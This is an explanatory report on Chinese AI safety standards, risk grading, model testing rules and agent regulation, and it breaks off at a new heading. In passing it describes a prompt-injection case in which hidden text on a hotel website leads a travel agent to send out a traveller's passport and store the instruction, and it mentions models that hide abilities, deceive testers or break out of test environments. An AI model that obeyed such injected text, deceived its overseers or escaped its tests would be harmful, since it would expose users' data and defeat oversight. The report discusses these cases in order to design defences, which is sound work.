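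The third edition is no more binding than the others. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls the edition a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. Wen adds that companies could win users' trust by adopting its recommendations. That incentive should work best for risks that customers notice, such as an agent that leaks their files or misuses their passwords. Few customers can tell whether a developer has checked its model for hidden abilities, so addressing that kind of risk depends much more on whether regulators decide to ask about such checks.

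## How do Chinese standards classify and grade AI risks and incidents?

Chinese standards bodies classify and grade AI risks to decide which systems need the closest attention, because regulators cannot examine every system for deception or hidden abilities. They classify a risk by type, such as a flaw in a model or a harm from its use, and grade it by severity, so that companies take more precautions against more serious risks. TC260 has updated its list of risk types every year. Its grading method is newer, and as of spring 2026 the committee had not yet written the standards companies would need to apply it.

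### Three dimensions and five grades

The first edition of the Framework introduced only the concept of grading AI systems, according to SESEC. The second edition added an appendix on grading risks, though the CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, spoke cautiously of "exploring" methods. Assessors consider three dimensions:

- **Application scenario:** what people use the system for. An error in surgery matters more than one in a film recommendation.
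- **Level of intelligence:** how capable the system is.
- **Scale of use:** how widely people use it.

They then choose one of five grades. Four have the same names as TC260's grades for AI incidents, but the two scales are numbered in opposite directions.

| Risk grade | Chinese name | SESEC's translation | Incident grade of the same name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 低 | Low | None |
| 2 | 一般 | Moderate | Level 4 (general) |
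| 3 | 较大 | Considerable | Level 3 (significant) |
| 4 | 重大 | Major | Level 2 (major) |
| 5 | 特别重大 | Extremely serious | Level 1 (especially major) |

The grade names don't specify the boundaries between grades, so TC260 refers companies to a separate national standard on grading.

The grading method probably changed little in the third edition. TC260 kept the three dimensions and the grading appendix, which takes up three pages of the Chinese text, compared with nine for the appendix on managing the risks of agents. State broadcaster CCTV reported that the new edition puts more emphasis on grading and on matching precautions to the grade. But the official release notice, carried by Xinhua, mentions an updated classification of risks and adjusted countermeasures, and doesn't mention any change to the grades.

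Sheehan and Singer found the second edition's version "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Its drafters wanted each sector's regulators to adapt it, which makes sense because the dimensions mean different things in different industries. A bank regulator might measure scale by the value of transactions, and a health regulator by the number of patients. But a "major" risk in banking may then not be comparable with one in medicine.

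### From a grade to precautions

TC260's secretariat set out how an organization would use the grades in *AI Application Security Guidelines*, a draft practice guide that it published for comment in January 2026. The draft is the general part of a series that will also include guides for particular industries. Its contributors include two of China's largest state-owned banks, data centres of the health, education and emergency ministries, and technology companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. Many of these organizations are mainly users of AI, and the procedure accordingly starts from a planned use, not from a model:

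1. The organization considers the ethical, economic and social effects of the project, and decides whether it has good reason to use AI at all.
2. It identifies the risks and sorts them into the Framework's three classes (inherent, application and derivative).
3. It weighs these risks together with the application scenario and the system's level of intelligence, and chooses one of the five grades.
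4. It assesses the "safety capability maturity" of everyone who will build or run the system, at each stage from planning to retirement.
5. It compares each party's maturity level with the risk grade. A party that falls short has to improve, or the organization has to replace it.
6. It chooses precautions, plans how to monitor the system and respond to emergencies, and names the person who bears primary responsibility.

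A high grade mainly reduces the number of companies that qualify to build or run the system. If a hospital graded a diagnostic tool as a major risk, the model's developer, the contractor who installed it and the hospital itself would all need a maturity level at least as high. The rule is sensible because one careless contractor can undo everyone else's precautions. But maturity levels rate organizations rather than models, so a developer with excellent procedures could still train a model that hides its abilities.

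No grade leads to a ban. In step 1, before it knows the grade, the organization decides whether the project is justified. After that, even an "extremely serious" risk only calls for more mature partners and suitable precautions. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits some uses.

The organization has to repeat its safety tests every year, and also when its monitoring shows a small change in risk. After a major incident, or a marked change in the scenario, level of intelligence or scale, it has to test whether its safety design still works and, if not, return to the planning stage. The drafters put no number on "marked". A change in scale is a reason to check a system again, but step 3 names only the scenario and the level of intelligence, followed by "and so on", so assessors could reasonably disagree about how much scale should count in the original grade.

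The draft guide asks companies to compare two scores, which depend on separate standards for grading applications and measuring maturity. Both standards were on TC260's list of priorities for the year in April 2026, according to AI Safety in China, so neither was finished when TC260 published the draft.

In March 2026, TC260 set up an AI Safety Working Group (WG9), led by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, to draft AI safety standards. Its predecessor had also covered quantum computing and other new technologies. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", which may give those risks a better chance of entering the grading standard. Under the draft guide, however, companies would identify risks using the second edition of the Framework. If the final version keeps that reference, companies could comply without consulting the third edition's entry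 on models that deceive their testers.

Chinese researchers have also noticed that there is no agreed method for grading risks. In *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin, Chen Jiyun and colleagues (2026) describe the existing schemes for classifying and grading language model risks as fragmented. They propose that AI tools and human experts together record real incidents on standardized "risk label cards". Assessors would then score each risk with an adapted version of DREAD, a method from software security. In the usual version, assessors rate how much damage an attack could do, how easily attackers could discover, carry out and repeat it, and how many users it would affect. Scores of this kind would make it easier to see why two assessors disagree. But Jia and colleagues use two classes of risk and three grades, while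 TC260 uses three classes and five grades, so companies could not transfer the results directly to TC260's scheme.

### Grading an incident after it happens

On 22 September 2025, a week after the second edition of the Framework, TC260 released a practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services. According to AI Safety in China, it closely follows China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents. It sorts AI incidents into three categories:

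- **Content:** the service produces illegal or harmful information. One example is an AI that shares techniques for hacking or stealing data.
- **Data:** someone leaks, alters or poisons data.
- **Cyberattack:** someone tampers with the model, for example, or overwhelms the service with traffic.

A provider then judges severity by the importance of the affected services or data, the loss to the business and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of Level 1, the most severe, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of Level 2. An incident can reach Level 1 without causing any deaths, and a campaign of false political messages would qualify.

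The guide divides emergency work into four phases. First, the provider prepares by appointing a response team, deciding when staff should alert their superiors, and holding drills. It then monitors the model's inputs, outputs, parameters and network traffic, with automatic alerts. When an incident occurs, the provider grades it, contains it and reports significant cases to regulators. Containment can mean suspending the service or retraining the model, though retraining is usually too slow to stop harm already under way. Finally, the provider reviews what happened and updates its plans.

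Reports to regulators help other companies only if someone passes on the lessons. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV that industry bodies could send incident notices to AI users and security firms and publish collections of cases.

The emergency guide barely covers frontier risks. AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks, and none to other dangerous misuse or to loss of control. Some of these events could still fit the guide's categories. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent might count as harmful content. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers is much harder to classify, because the guide's examples of cyberattacks are attacks on the AI service.

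The government's revised National Emergency Response Plan, from February 2025, lists AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, but monitoring is of little use unless companies tell officials what has gone wrong. The practice guide could supply part of that information, and its four severity grades give companies and local emergency offices common terms for describing how serious an incident is. But the guide is voluntary, so officials will receive reports under it only from companies that choose to follow it.

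### A worked example: a power grid and a shop

Suppose a regional grid company wants an AI agent to reroute electricity when a line fails. Twelve engineers would supervise it, and two million people live in the region. A small shop wants a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours and returns from a few hundred customers a month. The table applies the draft guide's steps to both. The cases and grades are illustrations, not official rulings.

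| Step | Grid agent | Shop chatbot | Where assessors could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the risks | Faulty plans, stolen credentials, hijacked tools, blackouts | Invented refund rules, leaked customer details | How improbable a risk must be before they can leave it out |
| Scenario | Critical infrastructure | Retail | Whether an agent that only advises engineers counts the same as one that acts |
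| Level of intelligence | Plans and acts | Answers questions | How to compare a narrow expert system with a general one |
| Scale | 12 users, 2 million people affected | A few hundred customers | Whether to count users or everyone affected |
| Grade | Considerable to extremely serious | Low | How to combine the dimensions |
| Maturity | Developer, installer and grid company all need a high level | Most suppliers would qualify | How to judge a supplier that reveals little about its model |
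| Precautions | Manual takeover, return to an earlier version, emergency shutdown | Content filter, off switch | How quickly a person must be able to take over |

The shop is easy to grade, but the grid agent's grade depends on how the assessor interprets scale and combines the scores. In the draft, TC260 asks for an overall judgement but gives no formula. An assessor might score each dimension from 1 to 5, then average the scores and round the result. The agent would get 5 for its scenario and 4 for its level of intelligence. If scale means the 12 engineers who use the agent, it gets 1 for scale and averages 3.3, which rounds to 3, a "considerable" risk. If scale means the two million people who depend on the grid, it gets 5 and averages 4.7, which rounds to 5, an "extremely serious" risk. The grid company might therefore be able to keep a contractor under the first reading that it would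 have to replace under the second.

Counting everyone affected seems closer to the purpose of grading than counting only users, because the number of users is a poor measure of an agent's effects on the physical world. Wen Yuheng, the AI law scholar quoted earlier, says in Hangzhou Net's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026) that the third edition of the Framework lists the risks of agents and robots separately because what an agent does in virtual space can now affect the physical world.

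The grid company would next have to test the agent. For AI that makes major decisions, the drafters recommend testing whether people can understand the decisions, whether these stay reliable when someone interferes with the inputs, and whether the system contains backdoors. Their checks for AI that controls physical devices, which cover unplanned collisions, violent shaking and stalling, suit a warehouse robot but not an electricity network. If the agent narrowly fails, the developers adjust the model and test again. If it fails badly, they redesign it.

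Stopping the agent can also be dangerous, because an abrupt shutdown halfway through a switching operation might leave other lines overloaded. The drafters recommend that operators be able to shut a system down or switch to a backup. A grid company would need the backup, and engineers who still know how to use it. The drafters also encourage organizations to arrange immediate, unconditional relief for people hurt in serious accidents, because fault is hard to establish when an AI system fails.

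The shop might have to start again later. Suppose it lets the chatbot issue refunds, and then a chain with 3,000 branches adopts the same system. The scenario is still retail, but the chatbot can now act, and far more people use it. The chain should test whether the original safety design still works, even if each expansion along the way seemed too minor to require a test.

Now suppose the grid agent misreads a sensor and blacks out half the region, with no attacker involved. Judged by social harm alone, this looks like a Level 1 or Level 2 incident. But it involves no illegal content, data leak or cyberattack, so it fits none of the emergency guide's three categories well. TC260 wrote the guide for providers of generative AI services, which Chinese standards define as services to the public, but the grid's agent is an internal tool. The draft on AI applications recommends the guide for emergency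 planning in general, so the grid company would still find it, but would have to adapt it.

### A dangerous model that nobody has deployed

The method works reasonably well for the grid agent because its danger comes from where people use it. Severe misuse and loss of control can begin long before a model is widely used. Suppose a laboratory trains a chemistry research model that only 30 of its staff can use, and they discover during testing that it can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent.

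The laboratory might conclude that it has nothing to grade, because TC260's draft defines an AI application as the use of AI in a particular setting to achieve an intended result. An experimental model with no planned product hardly fits that definition. If the laboratory instead counts its own research as the application, the scenario looks harmless and the scale is tiny. On the scoring above, the model might get 1 for scenario, 5 for level of intelligence and 1 for scale. The average is 2.3, which is a "moderate" risk, three grades below the worst.

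If the highest score on any one dimension decided the grade instead, the same model would be an "extremely serious" risk before it had any customers. This rule would put more systems in the top grades, including some that are capable but harmless, and companies would probably object to the cost. It would still be a better rule for rare, irreversible harms, because a low score for scale could not offset a dangerous ability.

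Even then, the level of intelligence is an imperfect measure of danger. A specialized protein-design tool may be unable to hold a conversation or plan a task, yet be more useful than a general chatbot to someone developing a biological weapon. To identify such a tool as dangerous, assessors would need to consider what harm its particular abilities could do. Some AI laboratories already set capability thresholds for this purpose.

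Under the draft, an organization grades a project at the planning stage, before it builds anything, and may return to that stage if it later finds a major new risk. A careful company that discovered its planned chatbot could help with weapons would therefore have a reason to stop and grade it again. This gives some protection, but it depends on the company finding the dangerous ability. The drafters' recommended tests cover harmful content, physical movement and important decisions, and a company could run all of them without checking whether a model deceives its testers or copies itself.

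Scale can also change too quickly for an annual review. If someone steals the chemistry model, or its developer releases it publicly, the number of possible users may go from 30 to millions in a day. The developer can't then find everyone who has a copy and assess their maturity.

Some AI models can cause harm without being deployed. In the third edition of the Framework, TC260 describes models that broke out of test environments and entered real outside systems. A test has no customers and no commercial purpose, so an assessor who looked only at intended use and scale would have graded those projects as low-risk before the intrusions.

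Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, propose grades for open-source AI that depend more on what a model can do. In their scheme, summarized in AI Safety in China, assessors would also consider how far the model could spread. The lowest of three tiers would cover models with low capability or restricted distribution, and the highest would cover very capable models that could pose serious threats if used maliciously. A permanent risk assessment centre, bringing together industry, safety experts and regulators, would standardize the tests.

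Under this scheme, the chemistry model would count as risky if its developer planned to publish it, but keeping it private could put it in the lowest tier, however dangerous it was. This is because Liao and Zhang designed their tiers for models that developers release. A regulator worried about theft or escape would have to grade a private model by the harm it could do if the restrictions failed.

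## What do the standards on model security require of a developer?

Companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public already face tests with exact numerical requirements, although TC260 is still working out how to grade AI applications. The tests are in GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard that supports registration with the CAC and took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the full standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). TC260 based the standard on a technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

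The contributors to the national standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with CNCERT/CC and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard's official English title translates *anquan* as "security", but CSET mostly uses "safety" because the drafters are mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, not sabotage. Most of the requirements concern the data that goes into a model and the content of its answers.

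### Checking the training data

A developer first takes a random sample from each data source, such as a website or a public dataset. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. The developer samples again after collecting, and may not train on data from any source that exceeds the same limit.

The developer then filters all the remaining data, for example with keywords or with models that sort content into categories. To check the filtering, assessors check by hand at least 4,000 items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be clean. They also use software to check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

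Developers must also be able to show where their data came from. They need licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data, collection records for data they gathered themselves, and users' permission to train on user input. If they use foreign data, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. Data labellers must pass an exam, and someone else must review their work. Two companion standards that took effect on the same day, GB/T 45652-2025 and GB/T 45674-2025, deal specifically with training data and labelling.

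These checks would do little to carry out the Framework's advice to keep weapons data out of training, because they screen for illegal and unhealthy content. A published paper on how to grow a virus is usually neither, so it would pass.

### The 31 risks

An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Assessors use the first 29 to judge training data and all 31 to judge a model's answers.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
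|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance |

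CSET's note on the May 2024 draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, describes the draft's main purpose as preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from hate speech to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The final list fits that description but also covers harms that concern regulators in most countries.

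### Testing the answers

The company writes its own test questions. It needs at least 2,000 to test what the model generates. These must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics.

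Assessors then draw random samples from these banks.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the 31 risks | 100 |
| Content of answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the 31 risks | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 |

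The pass marks are averages over all the risks, so a model can pass while doing very badly on one of them. Suppose a model promotes terrorism whenever a question gives it the chance, but behaves perfectly otherwise. If its developer wrote the minimum 50 questions on terrorism in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. The model would fail those 25 and still pass easily, because the limit is 100 failures. The refusal test is stricter, but the model could pass that too. With 20 terrorism questions in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and a model is allowed to answer up to 15 questions that it should refuse.

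The example shows that the pass marks are a poor defence against rare, severe harm, although regulators would be unlikely to register such a model if they noticed, and the standard separately requires models to refuse "obviously extreme" questions. Working instructions for a nerve agent would count as one failure, the same as an insult about someone's home region. A model that gave a dangerous answer to one question in every 1,000 would have about a 37% chance of giving none in a 1,000-question sample (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37).

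A 90% pass mark makes more sense for ordinary content, where one bad answer does limited damage and the provider can correct the model later. A better test for weapons would use separate questions written by specialists and allow almost no failures.

The software check may also miss weapons knowledge. Developers keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update at least once a week. Keywords can catch a banned slogan, but not a dangerous laboratory procedure written in ordinary scientific language. Classification models can do better, but the standard calls for them to cover the 31 risks, which do not include weapons knowledge.

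### Reporting the results

Under TC260-003, a company could assess itself or hire someone else. It marked each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attached evidence. If it missed a requirement, it could show that another measure worked equally well or explain how it planned to comply. For an in-house assessment, the people responsible for the company, the overall assessment and the legal part of the assessment all had to sign the report, though one person could sometimes sign in two roles.

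The national standard has no rule on signatures. It also puts most of the tests in an appendix marked "for reference". The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers are in the main text, but the sample sizes and the pass marks for refusals are only in the appendix. A company could therefore argue for a different method, but it would still have to persuade the CAC.

| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
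|---|---|---|
| Checking data by hand | 4,000 items in all | 4,000 items of each type |
| Foundation model from another company | Must be registered | No such clause |
| Supply of chips and software | Developer must assess its security | No such clause |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | No specific check | Regular checks |
| Models that run on a user's device | No specific rules | Safety module and updates |
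| Deception, self-replication, weapons | General warning, no test | No mention |

After launch, the provider must watch for malicious inputs, employ enough staff to monitor the service, and handle complaints. It must also repeat its safety assessment after important model updates. The standard doesn't define "important", so a company could add tools or memory to a chatbot and call the update minor.

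CSET considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### The missing warning about long-term risks

In February 2024, seven months before the first edition of the Framework, the committee told providers in TC260-003 to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. It told them to be cautious about AI that might be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to focus on risks such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

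But no company had to show that it had done anything about these risks. TC260-003 required an assessment of everything in chapters 5 to 8, and the warning was in chapter 4, so a developer could meet every requirement in the assessment without asking its model any questions about weapons.

The national standard omits the warning. Neither its requirements nor its list of 31 risks mentions deception by a model, self-replication, or biological or chemical weapons, and none of its tests specifically covers them.

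A company could still test for some weapons misuse under other headings. Instructions for making a bomb might count as promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health or "other content prohibited by laws". The company could also use some of its 870 free questions for chemistry and biology. But a careful attacker would avoid obviously extreme questions and might ask for help with a series of laboratory steps that each look harmless. The standard says models should answer all questions that are neither obviously extreme nor obvious attempts to produce illegal and unhealthy content, so it gives a developer little support for refusing borderline ones.

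Deception and self-replication don't fit this kind of test at all, because assessors judge only what an answer contains.

TC260 may still have been interested in these risks despite the omission. According to Concordia AI, TC260's January 2025 draft plan, published three months before the government issued the standard, covered 24 current and future standards, including new ones on loss of control, alignment, agents and risk assessment. It also included an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide" intended to address loss of control. The drafters may have thought these subjects needed their own standards, or that an instruction to "pay close attention" was too vague to check. Both would be reasonable, but removing the warning before its replacement was ready left the standard used for registration with nothing on these risks.

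The industry ministry is planning its own standards. Its AI standards committee, set up in December 2024, published a draft plan in March 2025 that covers interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), risk classification and the safety of agents. The committee aims to complete the standards in two to three years. They would be industry standards, which rank below national ones.

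### The AI safety working group

WG9 handles most of TC260's new work on AI. Its job includes studying existing AI security standards and proposing a system of new ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). That could mean replacing the January 2025 plan, which TC260 had not updated by April 2026.

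The group's chair is Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and AI Safety in China lists four vice-chairs: Zhang Zhen of CNCERT/CC, Wei Kai of CAICT, Sheng Xiaobao of the public security ministry's Third Research Institute, and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The group combines a laboratory that develops AI with bodies that deal with cyberattacks, industrial policy and policing. Its members will probably agree that preventing hacking is important, but may differ on how much time to spend on models that deceive their testers.

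In April 2026, TC260 named six priorities for the year:

- classifying and grading AI applications
- assessing organizations' safety capability maturity
- AI services that imitate human interaction
- agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

The list does not name loss of control or alignment. Guardrails are the closest item, because TC260's earlier plan linked them to loss of control. But engineers use the word for anything from a filter on a chatbot's answers to a system that stops an agent from acting, and a standard that covered only filters would add little to the existing tests.

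WG9 discussed 16 proposed national standards in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, with more than 350 people from over 200 organizations attending, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Proposals at this stage are not binding, and WG9 may still change or drop them. WG9 met again on 18 July at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Sina News reported afterwards that AI safety standards in six fields would soon go out for public comment.

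The table shows the latest known stage of the main documents, including some that other bodies are writing.

| Document or subject | Stage | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Public generative AI services (GB/T 45654-2025) | In force since November 2025 | Recommended, but used for registration |
| Training data and labelling (two GB/T standards) | In force since November 2025 | Recommended |
| Connections between agents (GB/Z 185-2026, eight parts) | Published by June 2026 | Guidance |
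| Agent appendix to Framework 3.0 | Published September 2026 | None |
| Safe use of the agent OpenClaw | Draft practice guide, spring 2026 | None |
| Grading AI applications | Draft, July 2026 | Not yet in force |
| Security of public agent applications | Planned, July 2026 | Mandatory once issued |
| Capability maturity and guardrails | 2026 priorities | Not yet in force |
| Loss of control and alignment | In the January 2025 draft plan | Not yet in force |

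The grading standard is the priority with the clearest progress. A draft came out in July, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026).

If WG9 wants tests for frontier risks, it could build on the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests that CAICT runs on AI systems. In February 2026, CAICT added a "frontier safety" section that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and AI Safety in China could not tell when CAICT would test for all of the frontier risks. CAICT's first results of 2026 were for agents on phones and other devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many failed to reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A developer that tested only for the 31 content risks could miss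 this problem.

### New rules for agents

Agents became a priority partly because of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. In March, CNCERT/CC warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make it leak data, and that it might misunderstand its user or install a malicious plugin. The Ministry of State Security published its own advice in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 responded with a draft practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw, and on choosing a cloud service to run it.

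Six months later, TC260 added an appendix called "Agentic AI risk management framework" to the Framework. In the Framework's main text, TC260 sorts the security risks of agents into four groups. The table compares these groups with the nearest requirements in the national standard.

| Part of the agent | What can go wrong | Nearest requirement in GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Someone steals its credentials or impersonates it, or it has more access than it needs | None |
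| Reasoning and planning | It misunderstands its task, strays from it or adopts an attacker's goal | Answers should match what the user intended |
| Tools | An attacker takes over a tool or corrupts the results it returns | Security audits of software components |
| Memory | It keeps data it should have deleted, or stores false information | Users can stop the provider from training on their inputs |

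The gaps are unsurprising, because the standard was written for services that generate content. But a company could pass all of the standard's tests and still sell an agent with far too much access to users' accounts.

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email and a payment card to book business trips. A hotel's website contains hidden text telling agents to send the site the traveller's passport. If the agent treats the text as an instruction, it may search the company's email for a copy of the passport and send it. It may also store the instruction in its memory and repeat the mistake when it books a different hotel for the next trip.

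Ordinary computer security offers a control for each step, and none of these controls depends on the agent detecting the trick. The company can give the agent its own account, so its actions are easy to trace, and block its access to old emails. It can require a person to approve any message with an attachment, and limit the agent to approved websites. It can also delete the agent's memory after each trip, or check where a stored instruction came from before the agent acts on it.

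The same controls would limit the damage if a model pursued a harmful goal of its own, because an agent without access to the payment system can't misuse it, whatever its reasons. But like an off switch, the controls are reliable only if the agent can't alter or get around the software that enforces them.

Other standards bodies have begun to define some of the technical parts. By early June 2026, China's standards authorities had approved eight guidance documents on how agents connect to one another, according to Qianlong's *Eight National Standards on Agent Interconnection Officially Released* (2026). The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the work with Huawei, Tsinghua University and others. The documents cover identity codes, how agents find and describe one another, and how they call tools. A common identity code could help investigators find out which agent did what. However,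 the documents are only guidance, and an agent with a valid identity can still do something harmful.

The most important project for developers is a mandatory standard, "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications". In July 2026, the national standards administration approved the plan to write it. Xinhua calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on the security of agents. The CAC's Party office oversees the project, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting with CNCERT/CC and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. The standard is meant to turn general red lines into requirements that inspectors can test and regulators can use to decide which products may enter the market.

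Xinhua lists leaks of information, permissions that escape control, misuse of tools and "deviation from intent" as growing threats. The Chinese term for "escape control", *shikong*, here refers only to an agent's access rights. Deviation from intent is closer to misalignment. If the final standard included a demanding test for deviation from intent, developers would face their first mandatory technical requirement on part of the loss-of-control problem. But like registration, the standard will cover only products offered to the public, not agents that a laboratory tests internally.

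## Which legal measures against severe AI harm exist or have been proposed?

The planned mandatory standard on agents will get its legal force from laws that are still limited. No Chinese statute specifically requires a developer to check whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a weapon. The legislature has passed one general clause on AI, and ministries have issued narrower rules. Several groups of scholars have drafted versions of the comprehensive law that the government first announced in 2023.

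### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

China revised its 2017 Cybersecurity Law for the first time on 28 October 2025, adding an article on AI (Article 20). The revised law took effect in January 2026. According to AI Safety in China's summary of the article, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power. It will also improve ethics guidelines, strengthen risk monitoring and evaluation, and encourage the use of AI in managing cybersecurity.

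Article 20 assigns all of these tasks to the government, in a chapter on how the state supports and promotes cybersecurity. It places no duties on developers, so regulators could not use it to punish a company for never testing a powerful model for dangerous abilities.

The clause could still be useful later because, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* points out, it gives future AI regulations a basis in statute. For example, the CAC might cite the passage on risk monitoring if it wanted companies to report models that deceive their testers.

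### Rules that companies already have to follow

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI are the most important binding rules for chatbots, but they cover less than the April 2023 draft did. Kawashima Fujio (2025), a legal scholar at Kobe University, describes that draft, issued by the CAC, as strongly focused on control, with rules from the development stage onward. Three months later, the CAC and six other departments issued a final version that was much more favorable to innovation.

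Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the two best-known drafts of an AI law, describe China's general approach in a *Science* article with co-authors from Alibaba, DeepSeek and elsewhere. According to AI Safety in China, they write that regulators focus on companies providing AI services and exempt scientific research and the open release of models. The rules therefore prohibit a public chatbot from giving bomb-making instructions but don't cover a laboratory's internal models, which also don't have to be registered.

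Within these limits, the CAC enforces the rules energetically. In April 2026 it began a campaign against AI abuse, and in the first phase it took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). It also acted against nine open-source datasets. The targets included unregistered models, weak content filters and poisoned data. One company, MiniMax, blocked people trying to write viruses and phishing software with its AI, but most of the campaign had little to do with severe harm. The second phase targets false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and paid online commenters.

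Rules on research ethics come closer to covering unreleased models. On 2 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued final measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that these committees must review projects before they proceed, and that certain high-risk projects need a further expert review. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", a phrase the final version removed.

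An ethics committee could in principle stop the chemistry model in the earlier example, which received a low risk grade because it had no customers. But the committee usually belongs to the institution proposing the project, and it can only object to dangers it foresees. An institution may instead hire an outside service centre, which cannot carry out both the first review and the expert review of the same project. CAICT and another state institute plan to write standards for assessing ethical risks. If these standards do not cover weapons or loss of control, many committees will probably not ask about those dangers.

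Regulators have weakened one requirement for human control because it was hard to carry out. A December 2025 draft on AI companions required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was considering suicide. The final version, in force since 15 July 2026, requires companies only to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies with millions of users could hardly have had staff ready to take over every such conversation, and they could make the same objection to constant human supervision of agents.

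### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

In May 2026, the CAC and two other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers are to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system flaws. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

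Suppose a company's agent is told to free up storage space and starts deleting customer records. The company needs a log or an alarm to discover this, a way to suspend the agent's access, and a backup the agent could not reach. The term "operational loss of control" fits this kind of accident well. It is a much narrower idea than AI competing with humans for power, but the same safeguards would be useful in the early stages of a more serious escape.

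Giving the user the final say is a weaker protection. It helps when an agent misunderstands a well-meaning user, but a criminal who wants the agent to attack a hospital's network would approve each step. Only the developer or the company hosting the agent could then refuse.

The guidelines have limited legal force. Their official title, as listed by Merits & Tree, includes the term "implementing opinions" (实施意见). Chinese ministries normally call their binding regulations "measures" or "provisions", as with the rules on generative AI and AI companions. They use opinions to tell companies and lower-level officials what the government wants, usually without attaching penalties. Reuters therefore probably overstates the guidelines' force when it writes, in the Straits Times report, that they "require" developers to improve these abilities. The CAC can still press companies to comply when it registers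 their services, and the mandatory standard on agents could later make some of the advice binding.

### What the scholars' draft laws would change

None of the scholars' draft laws has official status, but some of the drafters advise the government on AI legislation. The table shows the three main proposals.

| Draft | Led by | Date | Main way of controlling dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law 1.0 and 2.0 | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | August 2023, April 2024 | Permits for activities on a "negative list" |
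| AI Law (scholars' draft) | China University of Political Science and Law | March 2024 | Extra duties for "critical AI" |
| AI Basic Law 1.0 | Nanjing University | April 2026 | Banned uses and a high-risk class, with details left to later rules |

More drafts followed in autumn 2026, including one from Zhejiang University in October, according to a headline in Caixin.

#### Powerful models and permits

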